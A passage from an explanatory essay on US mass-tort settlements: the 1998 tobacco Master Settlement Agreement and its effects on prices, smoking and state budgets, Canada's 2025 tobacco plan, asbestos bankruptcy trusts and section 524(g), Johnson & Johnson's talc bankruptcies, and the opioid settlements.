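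Critics see the escrow laws as protection for the established companies. A firm founded after 1998 had deceived nobody, but it had to bear the same cost as the firms that had deceived people. The advertising limits may also have helped the established brands, since a new brand needs advertising more than Marlboro does. Competing companies would often like to agree to spend less on advertising. Competition law forbids such agreements, but the settlement let the tobacco companies make one legally.

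The most serious accusation is that the negotiations helped the companies to fix prices. The companies had been in a price war since April 1993, when Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents. Ciliberto and Kuminoff studied sales of 291 cigarette products at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1993 to 2002. They estimated how smokers respond to prices, allowing for addiction, and calculated what the companies would have charged under three competitive and three collusive models. Before the settlements, actual prices were far below all six predictions. Assuming the companies had sold at close to cost during the price war, prices after the settlements fitted only the model in which the companies colluded and planned their prices far ahead.

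This is suggestive, but it depends on strong assumptions, including that the companies could predict future prices perfectly. The data also come from a single city, and the price war would have had to end at some point even without a settlement.

Market shares give the critics less support. If the agreement was meant to keep competitors out, it has not done so very well. Philip Morris did have 49 per cent of the market in both 1998 and 2005, but that could mean either that the agreement froze the market or that the market was stable. Viscusi and Hersch found no clear rise in concentration, and sellers of discount brands grew. Over the much longer period that NAAG's figures now cover, the original companies' share of cigarettes sold fell from 93 per cent in 1999 to 85 per cent in 2003, stayed close to that for about a decade, and then dropped to 69 per cent by 2025.

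The states also reply that without the escrow laws, smokers could have switched to cheaper brands from companies outside the agreement, and the settlement would have done less for public health and state budgets.

### Did people smoke less?

In *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking*, Levy and Meara (2006) used the sudden 45-cent price rise, an increase of 21 per cent, to test how pregnant women respond to cigarette prices. American birth records show whether the mother smoked, and they compared 10 million births from before and after the settlement, between January 1996 and February 2000. Earlier research implied that smoking among pregnant women would fall by 7 to 21 per cent.

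The settlement reduced smoking during pregnancy only slightly. About 13 per cent of pregnant women smoked beforehand, and the share was already falling by 0.01 percentage points a month. The settlement brought an immediate extra drop of 0.3 points, according to *Did the 1998 Master Settlement Affect Prenatal Smoking?* (2011), NBER's summary of the research. That equals about two and a half years of the existing decline, but only around 2 per cent of the women who smoked. The drop among pregnant teenagers was twice as large. Women who continued to smoke cut their average of 11 cigarettes a day by only 0.2.

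One possible explanation is that women who still smoked during pregnancy in 1998 were unusually addicted. Another is that earlier studies overestimated the effect of prices, because states tend to raise cigarette taxes when attitudes to smoking are already changing. The study had no control group, since prices rose everywhere at once. But for the old predictions to be right, smoking among pregnant women would have had to start rising sharply for some other reason in the same month as the settlement.

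Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption*, found larger effects. They used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 to model smoking decisions, and estimated that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13 per cent among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5 per cent among those in between. Most of the effect came through prices, although other measures seem to have influenced younger smokers. Differences in timing and age help reconcile the two studies. Levy and Meara's data end 15 months after the settlement, and prices kept rising for years after that. Most mothers also belong to the age group where Sloan and Trogdon found the smaller effect.

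In 2000 more than 45 million American adults smoked, so even a 5 per cent reduction would mean over two million fewer smokers. That would still be a modest part of the total decline, since the adult smoking rate fell from 23.3 per cent in 2000 to 10.8 per cent in 2023, according to the American Lung Association (2026), and youth tobacco use is at its lowest level in 25 years. Smoking had been declining long before the settlement, with cigarette sales per person more than halving between 1971 and 2001.

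Several other policies reduced smoking after 1998. Between 1998 and 2008, all but five states raised their cigarette taxes. Twenty raised them by $1 a pack or more, over twice the settlement's cost per pack at the time, and New York raised its tax by $2.19. States also restricted smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* treats the settlement as the start of these changes and argues that the focus on cigarettes made other policies easier to pass.

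If that is right, the settlement deserves some of the credit for the effect of later taxes. In their study of taxes and prices, Sloan and Trogdon tested this by comparing cigarette taxes with beer taxes. States also tax beer to raise money and discourage a harmful habit, but beer had not faced major litigation. After allowing for state budgets, party control, neighbouring states' taxes and other factors, they found that cigarette taxes were about 10 cents a pack higher in 1999–2002 than in 1990–92, while beer taxes showed no significant change. They conclude that the litigation weakened the tobacco industry's influence over state legislatures. However, bad publicity about tobacco in the same years could have had a similar effect, and 10 cents is small compared with the increases that followed.

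### Where the money went

The states and territories in the agreement had received $176.4 billion by April 2026, well short of the $206 billion announced for the first 25 years, largely because cigarette sales fell so much. The original companies sold 73 per cent fewer cigarettes in 2025 than in 1999, and the 2026 payment was the smallest since the first year.

The agreement does not require the states to spend this money on reducing smoking, though many people assumed they would. From 2000 to 2005 the 46 states took in $52.6 billion, including money they borrowed against future payments. Almost a third went to health programmes, and only 3.5 per cent to tobacco control. Tennessee used its whole share to balance its budget. Michigan put 75 per cent into scholarships for high school students, and Kentucky set aside half to help tobacco farmers.

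By 2001, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had identified $11 billion in fees for the lawyers, and its count was incomplete. The settlement paid nothing directly to smokers who were ill.

In *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014) examined whether states that received more settlement money did more to control tobacco use. They used an index of 41 measures of each state's tobacco control resources, capacity and efforts, with an average near zero and most values between −2 and +4. The data cover all 50 states and the District of Columbia in 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2006. Each extra $1 of settlement money per resident per year was associated with a score 0.316 points lower.

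The study suggests that giving states more money did not lead them to do more about smoking, but it does not show that the payments made them weaken their policies. Taken literally, the result means that an extra $3 per person would move a state from the middle of the index to well below average, which seems too large an effect for so little money. Payments also rise and fall mostly with a national formula, so a comparison over only four years may pick up other things that changed at the same time.

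The settlement seems to have got state tobacco prevention programmes started. Only Arizona, California and Massachusetts spent any of their own money on prevention before 1999, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. By 2002 the states together were spending $750 million a year. They cut this to $457 million in 2012 and have budgeted $729 million for 2026, a large fall from 2002 after adjusting for inflation.

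Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* puts the 2026 figure at 3.4 per cent of the $21.7 billion that states will collect from tobacco. But about two thirds of that revenue comes from cigarette taxes, and the figure is about 10 per cent of the estimated $7 billion in settlement money alone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends spending $3.3 billion, more than four times the 2026 figure.

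More spending on tobacco control would probably have helped. Huang, Walton and colleagues (2015) note in *State Tobacco Control Program Spending* that cigarette sales have fallen faster in states that invested more in it than in the country as a whole. But those states may already have been more hostile to smoking. Viscusi and Hersch add that tobacco control isn't necessarily the best use of the money. A state that spent it on schools or health insurance may have done its residents as much good.

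### Borrowing against future smoking

Several states sold bonds to investors, who gave them cash at once in return for a claim on future settlement payments. States raised $16 billion this way between 2000 and 2005, led by New York with $4.2 billion, New Jersey with $2.8 billion and California with $2.5 billion. They spent most of it on budget deficits, building projects and other purposes unrelated to smoking. Selling these bonds leaves later taxpayers with less income from the settlement, although they may still have to pay for treating smokers.

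The bonds also gave states a reason to worry about the companies' finances, even when the threat came from smokers winning in court. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The ruling put the company's next payment to the states in doubt, and tobacco bonds lost 20 per cent of their value. California cancelled a planned bond sale, and New York could sell its own bonds only by promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

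It is less clear that the states have tried to keep people smoking. The payments made up less than 1 per cent of nearly every state's revenue in 2003, and most states later raised cigarette taxes, which reduces the number of packs sold and therefore the settlement money. The states seem to have been more concerned with keeping the companies solvent than with protecting their sales.

### Canada's settlement

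Canada reached a tobacco settlement in 2025 that was designed differently from the American one. Smokers in Quebec had won C$13.7 billion in two class actions, and an appeal court had upheld the judgment. In March 2019 the country's three main cigarette companies (Imperial Tobacco Canada; JTI-Macdonald; and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges) sought protection from their creditors. All ten provinces were also suing for health costs under laws their legislatures had passed to give them a direct claim against tobacco companies, whereas American states had relied mostly on legal theories that no court had tested.

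In *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice approved a C$32.5 billion settlement plan. The companies pay nearly all their cash at the start and then most of their after-tax income until they have paid the full amount, which should take about 20 years. In return, they and their foreign parent companies are released from all tobacco claims in Canada, including those of individual smokers. The American companies wanted similar protection but never got it.

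Individual smokers fare better under the Canadian plan than in the United States. The plan sets aside C$4.1 billion for those covered by the Quebec judgment and C$2.5 billion for people elsewhere with lung cancer, throat cancer or serious lung disease. The conditions are strict. The Quebec group, for example, includes only people who had smoked at least 87,600 cigarettes, equal to a pack a day for 12 years. Another C$1 billion goes to a foundation for research and programmes that benefit smokers who do not qualify. Provincial and territorial governments get C$24.7 billion, about three quarters of the total, according to *Health groups highlight gaps in $32.5 billion settlement agreement with tobacco companies* (So, 2025).

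The Canadian plan does much less as regulation. Les Hagen of Action on Smoking and Health complains in CKPG Today's *As provinces set to get smoking lawsuit cash* (2025) that it contains no measures to reduce smoking and lets the companies go on selling and marketing cigarettes without new restrictions. The payments also come out of profits, so they give the companies little reason to raise prices, since the most profitable price before the payment is still the most profitable after it. For the next two decades, the provinces, which regulate and tax cigarettes, will be paid faster if the companies make more money.

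## What did the asbestos trusts achieve?

Like the Canadian tobacco companies, many American asbestos manufacturers resolved their litigation in bankruptcy court. Roughly sixty trusts set up in these bankruptcies pay people who fall ill from asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral that builders, shipyards and car makers used for most of the twentieth century. People who inhale its fibres can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma, usually 10 to 50 years later. Far more victims have received money from the trusts than from the American tobacco suits, but most trusts pay only a small fraction of the value they assign to a claim.

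### From one insulation worker to a bankruptcy

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. He sued eleven manufacturers, including Johns-Manville and Fibreboard, but died before a jury awarded $79,436 in 1971. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the award and held that manufacturers were strictly liable if they failed to warn of dangers they should have known about. Until then, most sick workers had received only workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays modest benefits and bars suits against the employer. *Borel* showed them that they could sue the companies that made the products.

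Later plaintiffs found evidence that the manufacturers had known of the danger for decades. In 1934 a lawyer for Johns-Manville acknowledged the hazard in a letter and recommended covering it up, according to *Johns Manville*, a page by Mesothelioma Hope, which finds clients for asbestos lawyers. The *Borel* decision came nearly forty years after that letter, so the threat of liability probably had little influence in the 1930s.

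By August 1982 Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, faced more than 16,000 suits and expected tens of thousands more. It filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The company was still solvent, but it didn't know whom it owed or how much. In a typical bankruptcy a company knows both, as the law firm Motley Rice points out in *Johns Manville & Asbestos*.

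A shipyard worker who inhaled the company's fibres in 1965 might not develop mesothelioma until 2000. In 1982 he would have been healthy, with no reason to file a claim. If the bankruptcy paid only people who were already ill, it might leave nothing for him. If he kept the right to sue the reorganised company, investors would hesitate to put money into it. The court could not simply cancel his claim either, because the US Constitution generally requires notice and a chance to be heard before someone loses a legal right.

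The solution was a trust that opened in 1988 and took over the company's asbestos liabilities. A court order sent all claims to the trust, and a lawyer represented the people who were not yet ill. It was unclear whether a bankruptcy court had the power to do this, so in 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code.

### How section 524(g) works

*The Mass Tort Claimants Bargain* (2024) says that Section 524(g) is the only part of the Bankruptcy Code written specifically for mass torts, and that it covers only asbestos. A company that has faced asbestos suits files for bankruptcy and proposes a plan that creates a trust. The trust receives insurance money and the company's shares or other securities, and must be able to take majority control in specified circumstances. This reduces the judgment-proof problem, because claimants can draw on the company's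 future earnings as well as its remaining assets.

The court appoints a representative for future claimants, who negotiates for them and can object to the plan. At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must then approve the plan. The court must also find that suits outside the plan would threaten equal treatment, and that the trust can be expected to pay present and future claimants in "substantially the same manner", as *Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* explains.

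If the plan passes, the court issues a channelling injunction, which sends every present and future asbestos claim to the trust and forbids suits against the company. The injunction can also protect others, such as the company's insurers. Courts sometimes enforce the conditions in section 524(g) strictly. A federal appeals court reversed the approval of a plan for Plant Insulation, a company that had sold asbestos insulation, because the plan did not meet them.

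Future claimants have a representative but no vote. Courts have often counted every claim as worth $1 for voting, which gives someone with scarring and no symptoms the same vote as someone dying of mesothelioma. A law firm with thousands of clients can therefore strongly influence the result. According to *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* (2006), some firms represent only people with cancer and others mostly people without it, so even lawyers who agree on the total value of the claims may disagree about how to divide the money.

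### What a claimant receives

A trust pays

payment = scheduled value × payment percentage

where the scheduled value is the amount the trust assigns to a disease, and the payment percentage is the share of that amount it can afford.

The Manville trust values a mesothelioma claim at $350,000 and, as of August 2024, paid 5.1 per cent of a claim's value, so a claimant would receive $17,850. The law firm Gori Law lists the other scheduled values in *John Mansville Asbestos Trust Fund*. At the same percentage, severe asbestosis, valued at $95,000, would bring $4,845, and the mildest category of asbestosis or pleural disease (damage to the lining of the lungs), valued at $12,000, would bring $612. In 2024 the trust settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million, an average of roughly $3,650 each.

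Claimants need a diagnosis, evidence of exposure to Johns-Manville's products before the end of 1982, and at least ten years between first exposure and diagnosis. They don't have to persuade a jury that the company's fibres, rather than another company's, made them ill. These rules replace most of the argument over specific causation, which makes claims much cheaper to decide.

To set the payment percentage, a trust divides the money it expects to have by the scheduled value of all the claims it expects to receive. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and expects 10,000 claims worth $500,000 each, or $5 billion. Ignoring investment returns, it can pay 20 per cent, or $100,000 a claim. After it has paid 4,000 people, a new forecast shows 12,000 more claims to come instead of 6,000. The trust has $600 million left for claims worth $6 billion, so it cuts the percentage to 10, and everyone else receives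 $50,000. If it had expected 16,000 claims from the beginning, it could have paid everyone $62,500.

The Manville trust made a much larger mistake of this kind. It planned to pay claims in full and expected no more than 100,000 of them, but nearly 200,000 had arrived by 1992 and it had run out of money, according to the law firm Worthington & Caron. After a restructuring in 1995, it paid 10 per cent. Lederer (2005) told a US Senate committee that the trust cut this to 5 per cent in 2001 because claims had risen, and that it had received more than 690,000 claims by September 2005.

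Payment percentages can also rise. A table from a 2013 hearing in the Pennsylvania General Assembly shows the Manville trust paying 7.5 per cent, which came to $26,250 for mesothelioma. But trusts often cut them. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) announced a cut from 8 to 7 per cent. The Manville trust held about $558 million in late 2024, enough for roughly eleven years of payments at the 2024 rate, excluding investment returns.

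Brown, writing in the *Buffalo Law Review*, blames part of the decline on the trusts' governance. Current claimants have considerable control over the rules for paying claims and benefit from loose standards and generous payments, which leave less money for people who will become ill in twenty years. Honest forecasting errors would also make the percentages fall, so the decline alone does not show that current claimants have taken too much.

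### Why a class action could not do the same

Companies first tried to resolve future claims without going bankrupt. In January 1993, twenty asbestos companies and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers filed a class action and a proposed settlement on the same day. The class covered perhaps millions of people who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos but had not yet sued. The settlement set payments for each disease, without adjusting them for inflation, and offered nothing to people with no impairment. Only a few people a year could later choose to go to court instead.

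The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). The class members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, some had cancer while others were healthy, and their claims fell under the laws of different states. The Court held that these differences outweighed what the members had in common. It also saw a conflict of interest within the class, since people who were already ill wanted large payments immediately, while healthy people needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The same lawyers could not bargain for both groups. Many healthy people might also ignore a notice about the settlement, or not know that they had been exposed.

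*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a $1.535 billion settlement that class members could not opt out of. Courts allow this when a defendant has a limited fund that cannot pay every claim. But insurers would provide nearly all the money, while Fibreboard would contribute only $500,000 and keep almost all of its net worth of about $235 million. The Supreme Court held that the parties could not prove a fund was limited merely by agreeing on its size. The class also had the same conflict between present and future claimants as in *Amchem*.

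The two decisions protected future claimants from a deal others had made for them, but did not necessarily get them more money. Fibreboard went bankrupt with its new parent company in 2000. According to the 2013 Pennsylvania table, its trust was paying 7.6 per cent of a claim's value, or $10,260 for mesothelioma. Congress considered a national compensation fund but never passed one, so section 524(g) remained the main way to settle future asbestos claims.

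### Who received the money

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002, and the litigation had cost companies and insurers more than $70 billion, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Of each dollar, 42 cents went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to plaintiffs' lawyers' fees and related costs. Claimants received an average of roughly $40,000 each, though this includes both people with fatal cancer and people with no symptoms.

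By then, plaintiffs had sued more than 8,400 companies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' (2006) summary of RAND's research. Many of these companies had only used or sold products containing asbestos. As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to companies with a weaker connection to the harm but enough money to pay, so liability depended partly on solvency rather than fault.

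Liability and Insurance Week's *RAND study finds 730,000 asbestos claims, many claimants unimpaired* (2005) reports that more than 90 per cent of claims in the last years RAND studied came from people without cancer. Some evidence suggests that most of these people had no impairment. They could still have a sensible reason to file, because in many states the deadline for suing started to run when an X-ray first showed a change in the lungs. Someone who waited to see whether the disease got worse could lose the right to sue. But their payments came partly from money that people with cancer would later need. In 2002 the Manville trust revised its disease categories, scheduled values and evidence requirements, and the federal court in New York examined the revision in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2002).

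Estimates of how much money the trusts have left are hard to reconcile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion in 2011. Soon after, Brown counted nearly sixty, which had paid out more than $14 billion since 2006 and had about $18 billion left for the next four decades. The median payment percentage had fallen to 14%. Mesothelioma Hope's more recent page, *Mesothelioma and Asbestos Trust Funds*, gives a figure of more than $30 billion, but it is marketing and may rely on old figures. The Manville trust alone has paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants, according to Motley Rice.

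### Do some claimants get paid twice?

Most people with an asbestos disease inhaled fibres from several companies' products. They can claim from the trusts of bankrupt companies and sue those still solvent. In 2008 three lawyers who represent insurers, Shelley, Cohn and Arnold, argued that the lack of coordination between trusts and courts lets claimants collect compensation twice for the same injury. A plaintiff may tell a jury that one solvent company's product caused the illness, then tell several trusts that the bankrupt companies' products did.

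Suppose a jury values a worker's loss at $1 million, in a state where each company pays only for its share of the harm. If the jury hears about only one solvent company, it may order that company to pay all of it. If it also hears about the products of eight bankrupt manufacturers, it may order the solvent company to pay only a quarter, or $250,000. The 2013 Pennsylvania table lists eight trusts whose mesothelioma payments add up to $154,680. Counting both the verdict and the trust payments, the worker would receive about $1.15 million if the other exposures stayed hidden and about $405,000 if they were disclosed.

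The overpayment to the worker in this example is fairly small, but the solvent company pays four times its share. With full disclosure, the worker bears most of the loss that the bankrupt companies cannot cover. Much of the dispute is about who should bear that loss.

Companies' best evidence that plaintiffs withheld information about other asbestos exposure comes from the bankruptcy of Garlock, a gasket maker. In 2014 the judge reviewed 15 earlier suits against the company and found that in every one, plaintiffs or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other products. He estimated Garlock's liability at $125 million, while claimants' representatives had asked for at least $1 billion. But Garlock had chosen the 15 cases, so they do not show how common the practice was.

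Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that a worker exposed to ten companies' products is entitled to claim from all ten, and that ordinary settlements are confidential too. They also say companies demand trust records to delay trials, which matters because people with mesothelioma often die within a year or two of diagnosis. GAO interviewed trust officials in 2011, and none whose trusts audited claims reported finding fraud. However, those audits mainly checked whether a claim met the trust's own criteria, not whether it matched what the claimant had said in court.

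Several states now require plaintiffs to disclose their trust claims before trial. In 2025 Johnson & Johnson and other companies went to court to stop some trusts from deleting old claim records (covered in the National Law Review). Wholesale deletion would make it harder to find out how often claimants have given inconsistent accounts, so the companies' objection seems reasonable even if they have exaggerated the problem of inconsistent accounts.

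### Did lawsuits end the use of asbestos?

The trusts themselves have little effect on anyone's conduct. The Manville trust pays for exposure before 1983, and the company stopped making asbestos products in the 1980s. If the litigation worked as regulation, it did so through the threat of more suits. The U.S. Geological Survey's figures for asbestos consumption offer a rough test of whether it did.

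| Year | US consumption (tonnes) | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 668,000 | Congress creates the federal workplace safety agency, which sets its first asbestos limits in 1971 |
| 1973 | 803,000 | *Borel* decision; EPA bans most spray-on asbestos insulation |
| 1980 | 359,000 | A stricter workplace limit has applied since 1976; suits number in the thousands |
| 1990 | under 50,000 | Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982; workplace limit cut tenfold in 1986; EPA ban issued in 1989 |
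| Early 2020s | a few hundred | Chlorine manufacturers are almost the only users of raw asbestos; EPA bans chrysotile in 2024 |

American asbestos consumption peaked in the year of the *Borel* decision and fell by 55 per cent over the next seven years. The timing is consistent with liability driving companies away from asbestos, but in the same period workplace limits tightened, a recession hit construction and car making, and the public learned about the dangers. Most of the suits also came after this decline. Britain had far less litigation than the United States, and its consumption also fell by well over half between 1970 and 1990.

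The EPA's 1989 ban cannot explain the decline in asbestos consumption, because more than nine tenths of that decline had already happened. The ban would have ended nearly all uses in stages, but the Fifth Circuit struck down most of it in 1991, ruling that the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Companies could then legally have gone back to asbestos in many products, but consumption kept falling. Liability probably contributed, since any company that returned to asbestos could expect lawsuits and would have struggled to find insurance. Strict workplace limits and better substitutes also discouraged its use.

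Liability did not end all use of asbestos. Chlorine manufacturers kept using it in their equipment for another three decades, perhaps because few people were exposed and the companies expected few suits. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to comply.

The ban is still in force. Chemical industry groups challenged it as too strict, while a union and several public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no group had properly shown that the rule harmed its members (Judge Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that this is the first asbestos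 ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal, and that it does not regulate asbestos already in buildings.

### The Texas two-step

Johns-Manville put its whole business into bankruptcy. Some companies have since sought the same protection while keeping their business out of bankruptcy. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose which half receives each asset and liability. In a "Texas two-step", a company uses this law to move its tort liabilities into a new subsidiary, which then files for bankruptcy while the other half carries on as before.

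Supporters see this as an orderly way to pay everyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *Unlocking the Code* argues more generally that Chapter 11 gathers claims in one court, pools money from several sources and can cover future claimants. Critics object that a healthy company gets the main benefits of bankruptcy, including a halt to lawsuits, without giving its creditors a say in how it runs its business. The halt can also last for years. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, used the two-step for its asbestos claims in 2017, and its subsidiary was still in bankruptcy without an approved plan in 2025.

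Johnson & Johnson tried to use bankruptcy three times to resolve claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, in many cases because the talc allegedly contained asbestos. In October 2021 it created a subsidiary called LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised LTL up to about $61.5 billion to pay claims, so LTL was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had presumably made the promise to answer the accusation that it was abandoning the claimants. LTL filed again a few hours after the dismissal, with an $8.9 billion offer, and a judge rejected that case too.

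Johnson & Johnson's third attempt, in Texas in 2024, used another subsidiary, Red River Talc, and a settlement of about $9 billion. The company collected claimants' votes before filing. In March 2025 the judge refused to approve the plan, finding that the voting was seriously flawed and that the plan's releases protected too many other parties. The Supreme Court had limited such releases in 2024 in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, although its ruling did not affect section 524(g). Johnson & Johnson did not appeal and returned to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

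In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer suits if at least 95 per cent of claimants take part (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). The deal covers about 76,000 claims (The Irish Times, 2026, *J&J reaches $5.5bn talc deal that could end decade of litigation*), or roughly $72,000 each before lawyers' fees. A week earlier, a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs to show why their claims should survive when their witnesses could not directly link the company's talc to their cancers.

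The claimants seem to have done worse than they would have under the rejected $9 billion plan, but that plan would also have had to pay people who became ill later. An ordinary settlement cannot take away those people's right to sue. The failed bankruptcies also gave Johnson & Johnson time by stopping most talc trials for much of two years.

During the litigation, Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. It switched to a cornstarch version but maintained that the talc had been safe.

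## What did the opioid settlements achieve?

Companies that made, distributed or sold prescription opioids have agreed to pay American governments and other claimants about $60 billion over nearly two decades. Opioids are a family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. As with tobacco, most of the money goes to governments rather than to injured people, but these settlements require governments to spend most of it on addressing the harm from opioids. Large payments began in 2022. By then, most opioid deaths involved illegal fentanyl, and doctors were writing about half as many opioid prescriptions as ten years earlier.

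### Why patients lost their suits

OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's brand of oxycodone, releases the drug slowly, so one pill can hold a much larger dose than older painkillers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1995 and let Purdue state that slow release was "believed to reduce" its appeal to drug abusers. No clinical trial supported this, and users soon learned to crush the pills and take the whole dose at once.

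Engstrom and Rabin count more than 1,400 private suits against Purdue between April 2001 and January 2007. Few reached a jury. The FDA's approval made it hard to argue that the drug was badly designed. The learned-intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company usually has to warn only the doctor, weakened claims that Purdue had failed to warn patients. Even if the warning to doctors was inadequate, the patient had to show that a better one would have changed the prescription, and some doctors testified that it would not have.

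Many plaintiffs had also misused the drug, and some states' courts reject claims for injuries that result from the plaintiff's own crime. Others had taken several painkillers at once and could not show which one had harmed them. Courts refused class actions because patients had different doctors and different histories with the drug. In December 2003 Purdue issued a press release headed "65-0", its record in court so far. In 2007 it paid $75 million to about 5,000 people, or about $15,000 each before fees, but a confidentiality clause kept the payment out of the news.

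### Why the 2007 guilty plea changed little

In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to a federal felony, admitting that it had, with intent to defraud or mislead, marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company agreed to pay more than $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and agreed to pay $34 million, which Purdue covered. OxyContin sales rose from $1.5 billion in 2002 to almost $3 billion in 2009.

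The prosecutor told the Senate that the $600 million equalled 90 per cent of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. A payment smaller than the profit is too little to deter a company, even if the company is certain to have to pay it.

Purdue also promised the states that it would stop misrepresenting the drug's risks and run a programme to detect abuse and illegal resale. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to federal charges again, admitting that from May 2007, the month of its first plea, it had misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about how well it was preventing illegal resale, while still marketing to doctors it had good reason to suspect.

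The early state suits cost Purdue even less. West Virginia settled for $10 million in 2004, another 26 states and the District of Columbia shared $19.5 million in 2007, and Kentucky settled for $24 million in 2015. Kentucky also agreed to destroy the Purdue documents it held, so later plaintiffs lost a ready source of evidence.

### Thousands of governments before one judge

Governments began a new wave of suits in 2014. As in the tobacco cases, the companies could not blame a government for using the product. The governments also sued many more companies. Purdue made only about 3 per cent of the opioids prescribed between 2006 and 2012, while three distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, handled about 85 per cent of the country's drug supply. Federal rules require distributors to watch for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. The governments alleged that the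 distributors had shipped such orders anyway, and that pharmacy chains such as Walgreens, CVS and Walmart had ignored similar warning signs.

In December 2017 the judicial panel sent about 200 federal suits to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland, and the number later grew to about 2,700. Most states kept their suits in their own courts. Polster wanted a quick settlement, but a company that paid 2,700 governments could still face suits from the rest of the country's roughly 34,000 cities and counties. He therefore approved a "negotiation class" of all the cities and counties, which would vote on any offer. A divided panel of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, rejected the idea in September 2020.

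The companies eventually used the payments to limit lawsuits by local governments. Under the distributors' settlement, nearly half of the money a state could receive depended on its local governments signing releases or the state barring their suits.

### Public nuisance in court

A typical public nuisance is a blocked road or a polluted river. The governments argued that mass addiction also interferes with a right everyone shares, the right to public health, and that the companies should pay to abate it. As in the tobacco suits, the governments did not have to prove what had harmed any one person. They could also ask for the future cost of treatment, which is usually much larger than a county's past expenses.

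The public nuisance theory failed on appeal in Oklahoma, where the state had won the first trial. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of one year of abatement, although the company had sold only about 3 per cent of the prescription opioids in the state. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021 because the company did not control its pills after selling them, and because the harm was to individual users rather than to a right shared by the public. The court also worried that manufacturers could become liable indefinitely for any misused product.

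In the same month, a federal jury in Ohio found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had helped create a nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties. Judge Polster ordered them to pay $650.6 million over 15 years. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit asked Ohio's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court answered that it did not, because the legislature had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products. This reason was narrower than Oklahoma's because it depended on the wording of one state's statute.

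Later rulings have been mixed. A Baltimore jury awarded the city $266 million against two distributors in 2024, but the judge cut this to $52 million the next year. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a suit that Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding county had brought against the three large distributors and lost at trial in 2022. The court expected West Virginia's law to allow the claim. In early October 2026 the Sixth Circuit blocked hundreds of cases against pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers. It held that Polster had "clearly abused" his authority by letting plaintiffs add the managers as defendants so late, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs*.

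Most of the money came from companies that settled before courts had resolved these questions. The distributors and Johnson & Johnson announced their deal four months before the Oklahoma decision and kept to it afterwards. The pharmacies agreed to pay in late 2022, soon after Polster's award and two years before Ohio's court removed the legal basis for that award. The two counties that had won at trial then lost the award, but governments that had settled with the pharmacies kept their payments.

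### Who is paying

| Companies | Maximum payment | Payment period |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | 9 years |
| Teva (manufacturer) | $4.25 billion | 13 years |
| Allergan (manufacturer) | $2.4 billion | 7 years |
| Walgreens | $5.7 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | $5 billion | 10 years |
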